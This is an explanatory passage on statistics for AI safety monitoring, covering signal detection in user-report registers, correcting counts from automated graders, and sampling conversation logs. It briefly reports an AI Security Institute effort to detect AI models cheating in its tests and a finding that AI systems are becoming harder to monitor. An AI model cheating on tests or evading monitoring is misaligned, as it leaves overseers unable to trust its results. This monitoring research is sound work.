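Using a separate correction factor for each harm, group and period soon leaves too little data to estimate each one. If 30 monthly reports are divided between two levels of severity and two language groups, each category has an average of 7.5 reports and needs its own estimate of the reporting rate.

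Another approach is to ask how much reporting rates would have to differ to overturn a conclusion. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. They assumed that underreporting was similar in both groups. For the true death rates to be equal, manufacturers would have to report deaths in the first group about nine times as reliably as in the second. That seems unlikely, since they must report deaths in both. The first group therefore probably did have a higher death rate, though perhaps because its operations were more complex. A 20% difference between two groups' reports would be weak evidence that their true rates differed, because a small difference in reporting could explain it.

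## Finding warning signs in reports when the rate cannot be calculated

When drug regulators know neither exposure nor the reporting rate, they can still compare the mix of voluntary reports across products. If liver damage makes up 15% of the reports about one drug but 5% of the reports about all other drugs, the first drug may deserve a closer look. Statisticians call this comparison disproportionality analysis.

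Suppose a public register of user reports about AI assistants holds 400 reports about model A and 3,000 about other models. Self-harm is the subject of 60 of the reports about model A and 150 of the others.

| | Self-harm | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | *a* = 60 | *b* = 340 | 400 |
| Other models | *c* = 150 | *d* = 2,850 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

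PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) ≈ 3.4.

The 95% interval is about 2.3 to 4.0 for the first ratio and 2.4 to 4.6 for the second. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives two common rules for treating such a result as a signal. One requires the lower end of the interval to be above 1. The other requires a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Both usually also require at least three reports. Model A easily meets both rules.

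Neither ratio requires knowing exposure. If model A's use doubled and nothing else changed, *a* and *b* would both double and the ratios would stay the same. They would also stay the same if model A's users were half as likely to report problems of every kind. But this means the ratios measure how common self-harm failures are relative to a model's other failures. If model A accounts for half of all use, its users have sent 60% fewer self-harm reports per conversation than users of the other models. The PRR is still 3.0 because the gap is even larger for reports about everything else.

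### When a signal vanishes without a change in safety

A price rise now prompts 800 billing complaints about model A. The share of reports about self-harm falls to 5% (60 of 1,200), and both ratios drop to exactly 1.0, even though the model's replies haven't changed. An analyst could restore the signal by leaving out billing complaints, which have nothing to do with safety. Leaving out the 800 new reports would be harder to justify if they were about fabricated citations.

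Reports about other products can also hide a signal, which is called masking. If a lawsuit over model B prompts 450 extra self-harm reports, self-harm rises to 600 of the 3,450 reports about other models, and model A's PRR falls to 0.86. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) found severe masking in FDA reports of bone death. Its 34 control drugs should have had odds ratios near 1, but their median was 0.16. A few groups of drugs, including an HIV medicine that was the subject of lawsuits, dominated the reports of bone death and made other drugs look unusually safe. Removing the reports that named those drugs raised the median to 0.44.

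Such cases may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) cites earlier research that found that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. A register of AI reports might be more vulnerable to masking, since it would probably be much smaller and most of its reports could be about a few popular chatbots.

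### Small counts and many comparisons

Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. Under the assumption that a product and a harm are unrelated, the expected number of reports that mention both is

*E* = (reports about the product × reports about the harm) ÷ all reports.

If the expected count *E* is 0.01, a single report makes the observed count 100 times the expected one, even though one report is weak evidence. To address this, the statistician William DuMouchel proposed the gamma-Poisson shrinker in 1999, which pulls extreme ratios towards values typical of the whole database.

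In a simple version, the observed count *n* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*, where λ is the true ratio of observed to expected reports. A gamma distribution with parameters α and β describes which values of λ are plausible beforehand. The estimate is then

(*n* + α) ÷ (*E* + β).

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, set both parameters to 0.5, which reduces the ratio of 100 to 1.5/0.51, or 2.94. Model A has far more data, so the same formula hardly affects it. Its expected count is 400 × 210/3,400, or 24.7, and its ratio only falls from 2.43 to 2.40. (Both are below the PRR of 3.0 because the expected count includes model A's own reports.)

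DuMouchel's full method combines two gamma distributions, one for the many unrelated pairs of drugs and harms and one for the few real associations, and estimates both from the database. A common rule flags a pair if the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2. With the simple version above, the lower end for model A is about 1.9, so model A would miss this threshold despite meeting both rules for the PRR. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison across several databases in which the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of method.

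Newer methods estimate the number of groups of pairs from the data. One group may have ratios near zero because the product cannot cause the harm, as when no one reports harmful images from a text-only model. In simulations in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025), these methods estimated signal strength more accurately than most older methods and detected signals at least as well.

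The same paper's data cover six cholesterol drugs and 6,039 possible side effects, or 36,234 pairs. If none of the drugs caused any of the side effects, and in 2.5% of pairs chance alone lifted the lower end of the 95% interval above 1, there would be about 900 false signals. Shrinkage removes many of these. Analysts can also set their thresholds to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple comparisons.

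### Testing repeatedly as reports arrive

A regulator that wants to learn of a danger early has to keep checking reports as they come in, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. An analyst who applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance keeps growing with further batches.

Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published one for drug and vaccine monitoring in 2011, the maximized sequential probability ratio test. In its basic form, the analyst compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number μ expected from the doses given and the illness's usual rate. When *c* is larger than μ, the evidence is

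*c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ).

Ten cases when four are expected give a score of about 3.2. The analyst sets the alarm threshold in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is, say, 5%. But the expected count depends on the number of doses given, so this version of the test still requires exposure data.

### A test for harms to particular groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a sequential test that needs less information about use. It is meant to identify groups of people, such as women under 25, who may be suffering more harm than others from the same system, rather than to compare products. The analyst must know each group's share of users, but not how much they use the system. The test raises an alarm when a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users, where β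 is a factor the analyst chooses.

The researchers tried several versions, and one based on betting gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test assumes at first that the group sends at most 20% of the reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 for each report from the group and by 0.8 for each report from anyone else. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that a fair bet ever turns a stake of 1 into 200 is at most 1 in 200. An analyst who tests 20 groups and raises an alarm whenever a stake reaches 200 therefore has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm.

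If the group sends half of the reports, its stake will typically reach 200 after about 29 reports. With only one group to test, the threshold would be 10 and the alarm would come after about 13 reports. Testing 20 groups instead of one only slightly more than doubles the wait. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

An alarm shows that a group sends a disproportionate share of reports. To conclude that the group also suffers more harm, the analyst must assume that it does not report harm much more readily than others. If the group files at most *b* times the average number of reports per harm, its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, its risk is at least 40% above average.

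An analyst cannot determine *b* from the reports alone. The hypothetical assistant's English-speaking users noticed as many failures as everyone else combined but sent 24 of the 30 reports. If they make up half of the users, their share of reports is 1.6 times their share of users. The true value of *b* is also 1.6, so their risk is no higher than average. An analyst with the same proportions in a larger set of reports who assumed that *b* was 1.25 would wrongly conclude that English speakers noticed at least 28% more failures than the average user.

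Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Later studies with more data confirmed young men's higher risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. A regulator at the time would have had to learn of it another way, such as from doctors' case reports.

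Their second experiment used real mortgage applications and simulated complaints. The harm was a lender's refusal of an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. When such applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test with β at 1.2 needed 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged first averaged 1.7 times the normal risk. Raising β to 1.8 increased the wait to more than 16,000 reports. When people in the worst financial position complained most, a faster test with β at 1.6 flagged groups whose risk averaged only 5% above normal. The limit on false alarms did not prevent this, because it covers only errors about a group's share of the reports.

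### Comparing a product with its own past

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test to detect changes over time in 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The test could have raised an alarm by October 29, 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the over-agreeable update. This result is retrospective, and it depended on how well the software recognised the topic. The test never raised an alarm when the software used a description of therapy learned from the forum's first 16 weeks.

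The mix of complaints on the forum can also be very different from the mix of use. Emotional support or attachment played a part in at least 30% of the main complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, although an industry study had put such uses at under 2% of ChatGPT messages.

### What a signal justifies

A signal is a reason to investigate. In drug safety, specialists first check whether the side effect is already known, then read the individual reports for evidence that the drug caused it. For model A, investigators would read the 60 reported conversations to check whether the model encouraged self-harm or some users had simply mentioned it. The developer could also search its logs for similar conversations, which might eventually let it calculate a rate.

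The signal doesn't provide a rate or evidence of a cause. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that a product is twice as dangerous as one with a PRR of 3. In their review, Cutroneo and colleagues report that researchers found moderate to weak correlations between such ratios for drugs and the risks measured in proper studies. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a product is safe, as the billing complaints illustrate. They also advise against using the ratios to compare drugs, because people may report problems with one drug more readily than with another.

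Researchers often ignore these limits. In a sample of 100 published drug studies, many overstated the evidence that a drug caused the reported harm or drew unjustified conclusions about which drug was safer. Partly in response, 34 experts agreed on a 14-item checklist for publishing such analyses, described in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024). AI has no equivalent checklist, and Mengesha and colleagues found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

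A signal is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Dai and colleagues, who propose a system for collecting user reports about AI, contrast US vaccine monitoring with a federal database of consumer finance complaints. Vaccine officials look for patterns across reports, while the finance agency mainly passes each complaint to the company concerned. Dai and colleagues knew of no new law or enforcement action that had resulted from patterns in those complaints. An AI developer that ran its own register of reports could quickly withdraw a faulty update, but it could also ignore the signal. An outside organisation could apply public or legal pressure, but it would struggle to get the information needed to investigate.

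### What AI reports would need to contain

Databases of news events are poorly suited to these methods, which need reports of individual users' experiences with a particular product. A register of such reports would first need stable names for products and versions. Even drug names are inconsistent in FDA reports, where Haguinet and colleagues had to sort through 533,032 different product names to study 69 drugs.

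Another problem is that AI products often change without changing their names. Suppose 100 of the 400 reports about model A concern an update that lasted a week, and 45 of those are about self-harm. The PRR for that update is 9, while the PRR for the model's other versions is 1.0. Pooling all versions gives a PRR of 3.0, which hides both how severe the problem was and that it is over. A reporting button inside the product could attach the version and time automatically. Abraham and colleagues also ask for more detailed timestamps in AI incident data.

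The register would also need standard codes for harms, like the medical dictionary of thousands of terms that drug regulators use. The codes can be too narrow or too broad. If "encouraged self-harm" and "failed to discourage self-harm" have separate codes, each may have too few reports to produce a signal. But if both fall under "bad advice", thousands of reports about cooking and tax may hide the signal.

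Haguinet and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the estimate for each side effect draws on data about medically similar ones. This method detected 57% of real side effects (judged by later changes to the drugs' official labels), up from 50%, and detected them an average of five months earlier. But their figures imply that the share of other side effects wrongly flagged also rose, from about 25% to 32%.

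Duplicates are a particular danger when a shocking conversation spreads online. If 40 of the 60 self-harm reports about model A describe the same screenshot, counting those 40 as one leaves 21 self-harm reports out of 361. The PRR falls to about 1.2, and its 95% interval includes 1. Some duplicates usually remain even after drug regulators clean their data. Duplicate AI reports could be easier to find if each report included a conversation identifier, though people who report a screenshot they saw online wouldn't have one.

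Finally, the PRR depends on which products the analyst chooses for comparison. Suppose model A is a companion chatbot, designed for emotional conversations, and most of the other products are coding assistants. Model A's users are more likely than theirs to discuss self-harm, however good its replies are. If other companion chatbots account for 700 of the 3,000 comparison reports and 100 of the 150 about self-harm, model A's PRR against them alone is only 1.05. The original signal may therefore reflect what people use the model for. It could also mean that companion chatbots handle self-harm badly, which a comparison limited to companion chatbots would hide. For drugs, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

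## Correcting counts made by automated classifiers

A developer that can search its own logs with an automated grader doesn't have to rely on reports, but the grader makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

The hypothetical assistant's developer may review 70 million of the month's conversations. The true failure rate is 3 per 100,000, so 2,100 of them contain a failure. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5 per 100,000.

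| | Conversations | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,100 | 60% | 1,260 |
| Harmless | 69,997,900 | 0.005% | 3,500 |
| **Total** | **70,000,000** | **0.0068%** | **4,760** |

The grader labels more than 99.99% of the conversations correctly, but its precision, the share of its flags that are real failures, is only 26%. There are so many harmless conversations that even a low error rate on them produces most of the flags.

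Treating every flag as a failure would give a rate of 6.8 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate. False flags also make improvements look smaller. If an update halved the true rate, the flagged share would fall by only 13%, from 6.8 to 5.9 per 100,000.

### Working back from flags to failures

The flagged share *p* combines true and false flags:

*p* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*,

where *r* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Solving for *r* gives

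*r* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the assistant, the flagged share exceeds the false positive rate by 1.8 per 100,000, and dividing by 0.6 gives the true rate of 3.0 per 100,000.

This works only because the example supplies the exact error rates. A real developer has to estimate them, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected count.

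| Assumed false positive rate per 100,000 | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated true rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 4.7 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 60% | below zero |
| 5 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.6 |

An error of 1 in 100,000 in the false positive rate is enough to reverse the comparison with the forecast of 2. Over 70 million conversations, that error amounts to 700 flags, which the formula converts to about 1,170 failures. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity matters much less.

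### Confirming the flags by hand

To measure the grader's false positive rate, *f*, people have to label *m* harmless conversations and count how many the grader flags. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*f*/*m*). If *f* is about 5 per 100,000, reducing the margin to 1 per 100,000 takes about 1.9 million labelled conversations, or 160,000 hours of work at five minutes each.

Having people read the 4,760 flagged conversations takes far less work, about 400 hours. They discard the 3,500 false flags, so the false positive rate no longer affects the estimate. Dividing the 1,260 confirmed failures by the sensitivity gives an estimated 2,100 failures, or 3.0 per 100,000 conversations. If the developer measured the sensitivity on 100 known failures, of which the grader flagged 60, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 3.5 per 100,000. That is precise enough to conclude that the assistant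 did worse than forecast.

Finding 100 failures that resemble those in the logs is difficult. A developer reading conversations at random would need to read about 3.3 million to find that many, although it can sample unflagged conversations more efficiently. User reports are easier to collect, but failures that are obvious to users may also be obvious to the grader. The developer would then overestimate the grader's sensitivity and underestimate the failure rate.

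The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same difficulty when it searched for AI models cheating in its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, used examples that people had found to estimate the share of cases the monitor missed, and reported the resulting counts as lower bounds. This is sensible if few false positives remain, but a count with many false positives can exceed the true number, as the assistant's 4,760 flags do.

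Hand confirmation also needs enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. When there is a backlog, the confirmed count reflects how many flags reviewers have had time to read.

### Intervals that include the grader's errors

If a developer can't confirm every flag, its error bar should reflect the uncertainty about the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

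[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of conversations graded, *m*₀ the number of labelled harmless conversations and *m*₁ the number of labelled failures. The three terms in the square brackets come from chance variation in the flagged share, uncertainty about the false positive rate and uncertainty about the sensitivity.

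With 1.92 million labelled harmless conversations and 100 labelled failures, the assistant's 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 per 100,000, which still includes the forecast of 2. The false positive rate accounts for 89% of the variance, so labelling more failures would barely narrow the interval. For a fixed number of labels, the formula gives the narrowest interval with about 480 harmless conversations for each failure.

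In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers used only 200 labelled examples, but varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points. They were estimating quantities such as the share of correct answers on a benchmark, for which an interval ten percentage points wide may be good enough.

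When failures are rare, small calibration sets (the labelled examples used to measure the grader's errors) can give absurd results. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 harmless conversations. There is a 61% chance that the grader flags none of them, which would give an estimated false positive rate of zero and an estimated true failure rate of 11.3 per 100,000. If it flags one, the estimated false positive rate is 10 per 100,000 and the corrected failure rate is negative. Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each calibration count to improve estimates from small samples. When there are no false flags, their interval runs from zero to about 27 per 100,000, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be useful.

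### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample of the conversations, and the analyst subtracts the grader's average error in that sample from the flagged share:

estimated rate = flagged share − average of (grader's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For the assistant, false flags add 5 per 100,000 to the average error and missed failures subtract 1.2, so it is 3.8. Subtracting this from 6.8 gives 3.0. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference.

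Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version reduces the variance further by giving less weight to a less informative grader. The table applies their variance formulas to the assistant, assuming that people label every conversation correctly.

| Method | What people label | 95% interval per 100,000 |
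|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.92 million random conversations | 1.2–4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | The same | 1.9–4.1 |
| Counting the failures in the sample, without a grader | The same | 2.2–3.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | The same | 2.3–3.7 |
| Confirmed flags divided by sensitivity | 4,760 flags and 100 known failures | 2.5–3.5 |

Counting the 58 or so failures in the labelled sample without using the grader gives a narrower interval than either untuned method. Lee and colleagues found something similar for much more common outcomes. They tested seven AI judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

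Prediction-powered inference fails if the labelled conversations are not a random sample of the conversations the developer wants to measure. Suppose the labels come from an earlier month, when the true failure rate was 1 per 100,000. The classifier's average error was then 4.6 per 100,000, so the method estimates this month's rate as 2.2 per 100,000 instead of 3.0. The estimate is much less accurate if the developer fills half of the labelled set with known failures, which it might do because failures are so hard to find. Without reweighting, the method would then estimate that 20% of all conversations fail.

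Neither problem affects the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it uses failures only to measure sensitivity and harmless conversations only to measure the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the labelled set had a different success rate from the test set. But the correction requires both of the grader's error rates to be the same in the two sets.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

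OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated how often users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Its estimates are the best-known automated counts of rare events in real chatbot use.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
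| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

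These figures describe users rather than failures, since ChatGPT may have responded well. They can help estimate exposure for failures such as encouraging self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues used one of them this way.

OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially". Its announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the false positive rate of the graders, and both could greatly affect the estimates. For example, the psychosis figure of 10 per 100,000 messages may be the raw share flagged. If it is, and the graders' sensitivity is 60%, the true share is 13.3 per 100,000 with a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000, but 3.3 with a false positive rate of 8.

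In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to trade precision against recall, or sensitivity, so it accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, in a population of a million, a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones.

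The hypothetical developer faces the same choice. Suppose it makes the grader flag more readily, which raises the sensitivity to 80% and the false positive rate to 50 per 100,000. The grader catches 420 more failures, but reviewers have 36,680 flags to read, which takes about 3,100 hours instead of 400.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in real conversations about mental health by 65%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same update reduced the failure rate on a mental health test from 73% to 7%, a cut of about 90%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the older model's high failure rate. OpenAI says such error rates do not represent average use.

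Two later OpenAI updates contain no new prevalence figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, describes new tests using simulated long conversations, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports better scores on difficult cases. In April, the health news site STAT was still using the October 2025 percentages, according to an excerpt in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026). Even if OpenAI publishes new figures, a difference from the October figures may not reflect a change in users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its measuring tools would evolve and that later results might not be directly comparable.

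### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from OpenAI's models about serious mental health situations for the company's announcement, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

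If every reply had a correct label and the clinicians made independent mistakes, agreement at that level would mean each clinician was right about 82% to 87% of the time. But some disagreements may not be mistakes. One clinician may think a reply should have given a crisis number immediately, while another thinks this would have ended a useful conversation. In such cases there may be no correct label for a grader to match, and its measured sensitivity depends on whose judgment the developer adopts.

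A developer can show how much disagreement between experts matters by reporting the failure rate under more than one rule. Suppose two experts read all 4,760 of the assistant's flags, and 1,000 are failures according to both experts and 1,520 according to at least one. If the sensitivity is 60% under either rule, the failure rate is 2.4 per 100,000 when both experts must agree and 3.6 when one is enough. Both rates are above the forecast, so the disagreement does not change the conclusion. In practice, the developer would have to measure the sensitivity separately under each rule.

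Ordinary human error matters much more when people label random conversations than when they review flags. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations a failure, they will record 10 false failures per 100,000 random conversations, alongside the 3 real ones. Reviewers who wrongly confirmed 1% of the 3,500 false flags would add only 35 cases to the 1,260 real ones.

People also miss failures. OpenAI has described AI judges finding problems that users apparently couldn't perceive in their own conversations. If a judge flags such a problem and a human reviewer overlooks it, the developer will count a correct flag as a false positive.

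### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A second model judged the agent's conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a smaller batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them.

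The judge had flagged many of the problems. Across 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms an order. But the judge could score conversations only on understanding the customer's intent, personalisation and "brand voice", and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores, because its designers had programmed it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

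No formula can recover the defect rate (*r*) from this gate's output, because its sensitivity to these defects (*s*) and its false positive rate (*f*) were both zero. The flagged share, *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*, is zero whether the agent fails in 1% of conversations or in all of them, and the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero.

A count of zero can still be informative if the gate's sensitivity is known to be well above zero. If a gate caught 20% of defective conversations and half of all conversations were defective, the chance of no flags in 100 conversations would be about 1 in 40,000, so the developer could rule out a defect rate that high. But the developer needs evidence from outside the gate to know its sensitivity, and for the coffee agent such evidence would have shown that the gate didn't check for these defects.

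The study's exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It covers one agent, and the test conversations came from software that favoured complicated orders, where the gate was weakest. Only one analyst reviewed the batch of 100. When two people independently reviewed 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect, so the batch of 100 may well contain more than 23 defects.

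A developer can look for such a fault by running known failures through the whole system and checking whether they appear in the final count. Outsiders tried something similar with the alerts ChatGPT is meant to send parents. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall result in its title. Dividing 2 by 450 would not give the alerts' sensitivity, because several prompts may belong to the same conversation and should not each trigger an alert.

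OpenAI disputes the findings. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, quotes the company as saying that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, which ran the tests, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none received a timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right, the alerts had a sensitivity of zero during those first hours, regardless of how accurate the underlying grader was.

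### When the grader's accuracy changes

A developer usually measures sensitivity on failures it already knows about, often from an older model. A new model may fail in ways that are harder to spot. Suppose the grader caught 60% of the assistant's old failures but catches only 40% of the new ones. Reviewers confirm 840 of the 2,100 failures in the reviewable logs. Dividing 840 by the outdated 60% gives an estimate of 1,400 failures, or 2.0 per 100,000, which matches the developer's forecast. If the developer used the same grader to make the forecast, the match would look even more convincing.

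In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a grader can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, even when the questions are the same. The study measured accuracy as sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. In mathematics, the scores were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

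These differences can make a corrected count worse than an uncorrected one. In one comparison of two models, Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, and the corrected result ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The bias grows as the grader's score approaches zero, because the correction divides by that score. Fiedler recommends checking the grader on each model before sharing a calibration between them.

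But that score is a poor guide to precision when failures are rare. The hypothetical assistant's grader scores 0.59995. If its false positive rate were ten times as high, it would still score 0.5995, but its precision would fall from 26% to about 3%.

Sensitivity can also fall because the failures change. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI explains that a request may look harmless until it is read alongside signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A grader that reads one conversation at a time will miss such cases, and measuring its sensitivity on single conversations won't reveal the problem. Failures may become even harder to detect in future models, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

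A developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity again after each major release, separately for each kind of failure, using failures from the new model. Suppose the assistant's grader catches 80% of wrong drug doses but only 20% of failures to recognise an emergency. If the two kinds are equally common, the grader's overall sensitivity is 50%. If an update eliminates the wrong doses and leaves the other kind unchanged, the confirmed count falls by 80% although the true number of failures falls only by half. As with reporting rates, applying a single correction factor to both kinds would still show an 80% fall.

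Replacing the grader with a better one also raises the confirmed count, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Before comparing the new counts with the old ones, the developer can measure this increase by running both graders on the same month's conversations and having people check the flags from each.

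## Sampling conversation logs under privacy limits

The hypothetical assistant's grader missed 840 of the 2,100 failures in the logs that the developer is allowed to review. The developer can estimate this number from the grader's sensitivity to known failures, but known failures may be easier to spot than the ones the grader missed. The cleanest check is to have people read a random sample of the conversations the grader did not flag. Every missed failure then has the same chance of selection, regardless of whether it resembles earlier failures or the user complained.

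The drawback is how much reviewers must read. The 840 missed failures lie among about 70 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 100,000 contains 1.2 of them on average. Reading that many conversations takes about 8,300 hours at five minutes each, and reviewers have a 30% chance of finding no failures. If they find exactly one, the estimate is 700 missed failures, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 3,900. To get within 20% of the true number, they would have to read about 8 million conversations.

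### Reading risky conversations more often

Reviewers will find more failures if they focus on the conversations most likely to contain one. A second model could score every unflagged conversation for risk, for example by checking whether the user mentions chest pain or a child's medicine. Suppose the riskiest 1%, about 700,000 conversations, contain 80% of the missed failures, or 672. A random sample of 100,000 from this group would contain about 96 failures, compared with 1.2 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged conversations.

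Those 96 are useful examples for improving the grader, but they greatly overstate how common missed failures are. To correct for this, the analyst counts each failure found as 1/π failures, where π is the probability that its conversation entered the sample. Let *y* be 1 if a conversation contains a missed failure and 0 if it doesn't. The conversation enters the sample with probability π and then adds *y*/π to the estimate, so its average contribution is

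π × (*y*/π) = *y*.

The sum of these contributions over all conversations equals the true number of missed failures, however uneven the probabilities are, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection. A conversation with no chance of selection contributes nothing, even if it contains a failure. Reviewers who read only the riskiest 1% would estimate 672 missed failures, and nothing in their sample would reveal the other 168.

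Suppose the developer splits its sample equally between the two groups.

| Group | Unflagged conversations | Missed failures | Sample | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 700,000 | 672 | 50,000 | 48 | 14 |
| The rest | 69.3 million | 168 | 50,000 | 0.12 | 1,386 |

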